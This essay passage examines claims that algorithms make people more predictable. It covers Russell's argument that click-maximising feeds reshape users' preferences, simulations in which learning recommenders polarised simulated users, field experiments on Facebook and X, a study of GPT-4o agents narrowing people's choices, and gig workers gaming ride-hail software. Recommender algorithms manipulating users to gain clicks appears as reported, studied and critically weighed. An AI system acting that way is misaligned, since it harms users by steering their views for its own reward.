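The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks social media companies have already built something like the exaggerating model. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that the best way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" (quoted in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum). He says the clicks of people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm gets more clicks by making people more extreme. Franklin (2022) suggests a simpler route, in which feeds recommend a narrow selection, making people alike and so more predictable.

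Suppose a feed shows someone one item a day for 100 days. If the items are varied, she clicks on 30% of them, or 30 in all. If they are all political posts from one side, she clicks on 20% of them for the first 20 days. By then the posts have gradually made her a partisan, and she clicks on 40% of them for the remaining 80 days, which brings the total to 4 + 32 = 36 clicks. An algorithm that maximizes clicks over all 100 days would therefore show her the partisan posts, although one that maximizes only each day's clicks would keep showing her varied items.

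Russell's argument therefore holds only if the algorithm plans ahead and the user's tastes change this easily. It also equates being predictable with being profitable, but a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and unprofitable.

Simulations show the mechanism can work. In 2021 Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh had a learning algorithm recommend political content to simulated users whose views shifted with what they saw. It learned to polarise them early, then recommend content that matched their new views. But researchers choose how easily simulated users change. The thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) deliberately gave algorithms incentives to manipulate simulated users. It says it does not set out to prove that such manipulation happens now, or even that current systems could do it.

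The forum post expresses doubt that prediction and control make people more predictable. It argues that changing what people want is hard, so any gain from doing so would probably be lost among random variation and the much larger gains from showing people what they already like. The post adds that a feed can make someone's clicks easier to predict by introducing them to a new channel, which changes what they know about but may not change their preferences. A reply points out that Facebook had at least experimented with using an algorithm capable of some planning to decide when to send notifications.

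Field experiments have tested the political part of the claim. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't change measurably. In an experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered people's feeds on X for ten days to show more or fewer posts hostile to the other party. This moved feelings towards that party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

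The results are compatible, since one team changed the order of the whole feed and the other targeted hostile posts. Three months may also be too short to undo the effects of using a feed for years. But neither experiment measured whether people became easier to predict, so the central part of Russell's claim is still supported only by theory and simulation.

### Agents that choose for people

Unlike a feed, an AI agent can make choices for the user. *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Sandra Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) supports a narrower conclusion about such agents than the one in a summary by Columbia Business School, where Matz is a professor. The school says the research found that generic agents made everyone more alike and personalised agents made each person more predictable.

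Its first study used more than 110,000 choices from the Facebook profiles of 1,000 Americans, who had shared their data with a research project between 2007 and 2012. The researchers took pairs of pages that a person already followed and asked GPT-4o which one the person should follow next. They gave the generic agent no information about the person. They gave the personalised agent the person's age and gender, ten other pages the person followed, and a 20-line summary of the person's personality and interests that GPT-4o had written from their posts. For comparison, the researchers also picked one page from each pair at random.

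Both agents favoured popular pages. Eminem's page had 12,353 followers in the data and Edith Piaf's had 69, so an agent that tends to pick pages like Eminem's makes its users look more alike. This effect was small for both agents, but larger for the generic one (*d* = 0.21) than for the personalised one (*d* = 0.08).

The personalised agent narrowed the range of topics more than the generic agent did, which Matz and colleagues measured with entropy. If someone's pages are spread evenly over music, sport, television and travel, the score is 1, the highest possible. If an agent picks music half the time and divides the rest evenly, the score falls to about 0.90, and someone who always guessed music as the topic of the next page would be right half the time instead of a quarter. The personalised agent lowered the score by *d* = 0.31 and the generic agent by *d* = 0.21. The personalised agent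 also chose pages whose followers had more similar personalities, while the generic agent's choices became more varied in their followers' personalities.

An agent that always picks the most likely option will narrow the range of things a person gets, even if its model of them is accurate. If someone watches comedies on six nights in ten and thrillers on the other four, the agent will pick a comedy every night. A comedy is the best guess for any single night, but picking only comedies misrepresents the person's taste.

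Nobody in the first study had let an agent decide for them, so Matz and colleagues ran a second with 348 people, who each chose 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 films, books and podcasts. Agents then chose from the same lists, some personalised with a summary of the person's ChatGPT history. The generic agents' choices were again far more mainstream than people's own, but they covered a wider range. The personalised agents' choices were less mainstream than people's own, the reverse of the first study. They were spread about as evenly across categories as people's own, but the items resembled one another more. The losses were greater when agents chose one item at a time, and when they knew what the person had already picked from that list.

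ChatGPT had sorted the lists for some participants, either generically or to suit their tastes. This made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their own choices were. This suggests that people keep most of their range when they choose from an AI's suggestions, and that the range narrows when the agent chooses for them. But Matz and colleagues measured variety and didn't test whether participants became easier to predict. They also didn't follow people who had lived with an agent's choices to see whether their own tastes narrowed, as Arendt's warning would suggest.

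### Gaming the measure

People also adapt to the systems that score them. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a kind of performative prediction, using the example of loan applicants who change the features a bank's model uses. Suppose half the applicants hold two credit cards and default 5% of the time, and the other half hold six and default 15% of the time. If everyone with six cancels four before applying, all the applicants look the same, with an average default rate of 10%, and the bank can no longer use the number of cards to predict who will default. Defaults have become harder to predict, even though the number of cards each applicant holds has become easier to predict.

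The bank can retrain its model on something harder to fake. Perdomo and colleagues show that if applicants can change their records only slightly, repeated retraining settles on a model that does nearly as well as the best one available. Gaming therefore protects people most when records are easy to change and the institution is slow to notice.

### Work under an algorithm

Software gives Uber and Lyft drivers jobs, sets their pay and can suspend them. *Freedom under algorithms* (2025) argues that such management takes away a worker's ability to foresee what their choices will lead to. It compares the worker to a diner who keeps ordering the healthiest dish and keeps getting something random. Drivers report decisions that they can neither anticipate nor easily contest, and they can't get to know an algorithm as they would a human boss. The company thus becomes harder for drivers to predict,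 though it can still observe every trip they make.

Some drivers resist by manipulating the data the software collects. In a seven-year study of ride-hailing published in 2024, Lindsey Cameron found that some drivers mostly followed the app's prompts while others worked around them. Both groups felt they were making real choices and willingly kept working in ways that served the company. Outwitting the app over one fare may make a driver more likely to keep working.

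Drivers can achieve more together than alone. In 2019 a Washington television station reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps at the same moment, several times a night. The software registered a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers switched back on. A single driver who tried this would only have lost work. Drivers can surprise the company this way only if they are predictable enough to trust one another to switch off. Arendt thought promises served a similar purpose, letting people rely on one another when the future is uncertain.

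A group may not need to be large to influence what an algorithm learns. In 2023 Moritz Hardt and colleagues simulated freelancers who agreed to alter their CVs in the same way before a platform trained a model on the CVs. Altering a very small share of the CVs gave the group considerable control over the model. However, the platform in these experiments didn't try to stop them, and a company that discovers the pattern can change its software.

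### When pressure backfires

People sometimes resist without any plan because of what psychologists call reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. Gavan Fitzsimons and Donald Lehmann found in 2004 that when experts or software gave people unrequested advice against an option they already liked, some of them deliberately did the opposite. Reactance limits crude steering, but only when people notice the pressure. A machine's involvement doesn't reliably provoke it either. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) notes that researchers now dispute the idea that people are reluctant by default to let machines decide.

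An experiment that Franklin cites suggests that people may not notice changes even to their own stated moral views. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people to fill in a survey of moral opinions, then used a trick page to reverse the meaning of two of their answers. When asked to explain those answers, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. Nobody had put pressure on them, so they had nothing to react against. The false record of their views predicted fairly well what they would say, at least for the length of a conversation.
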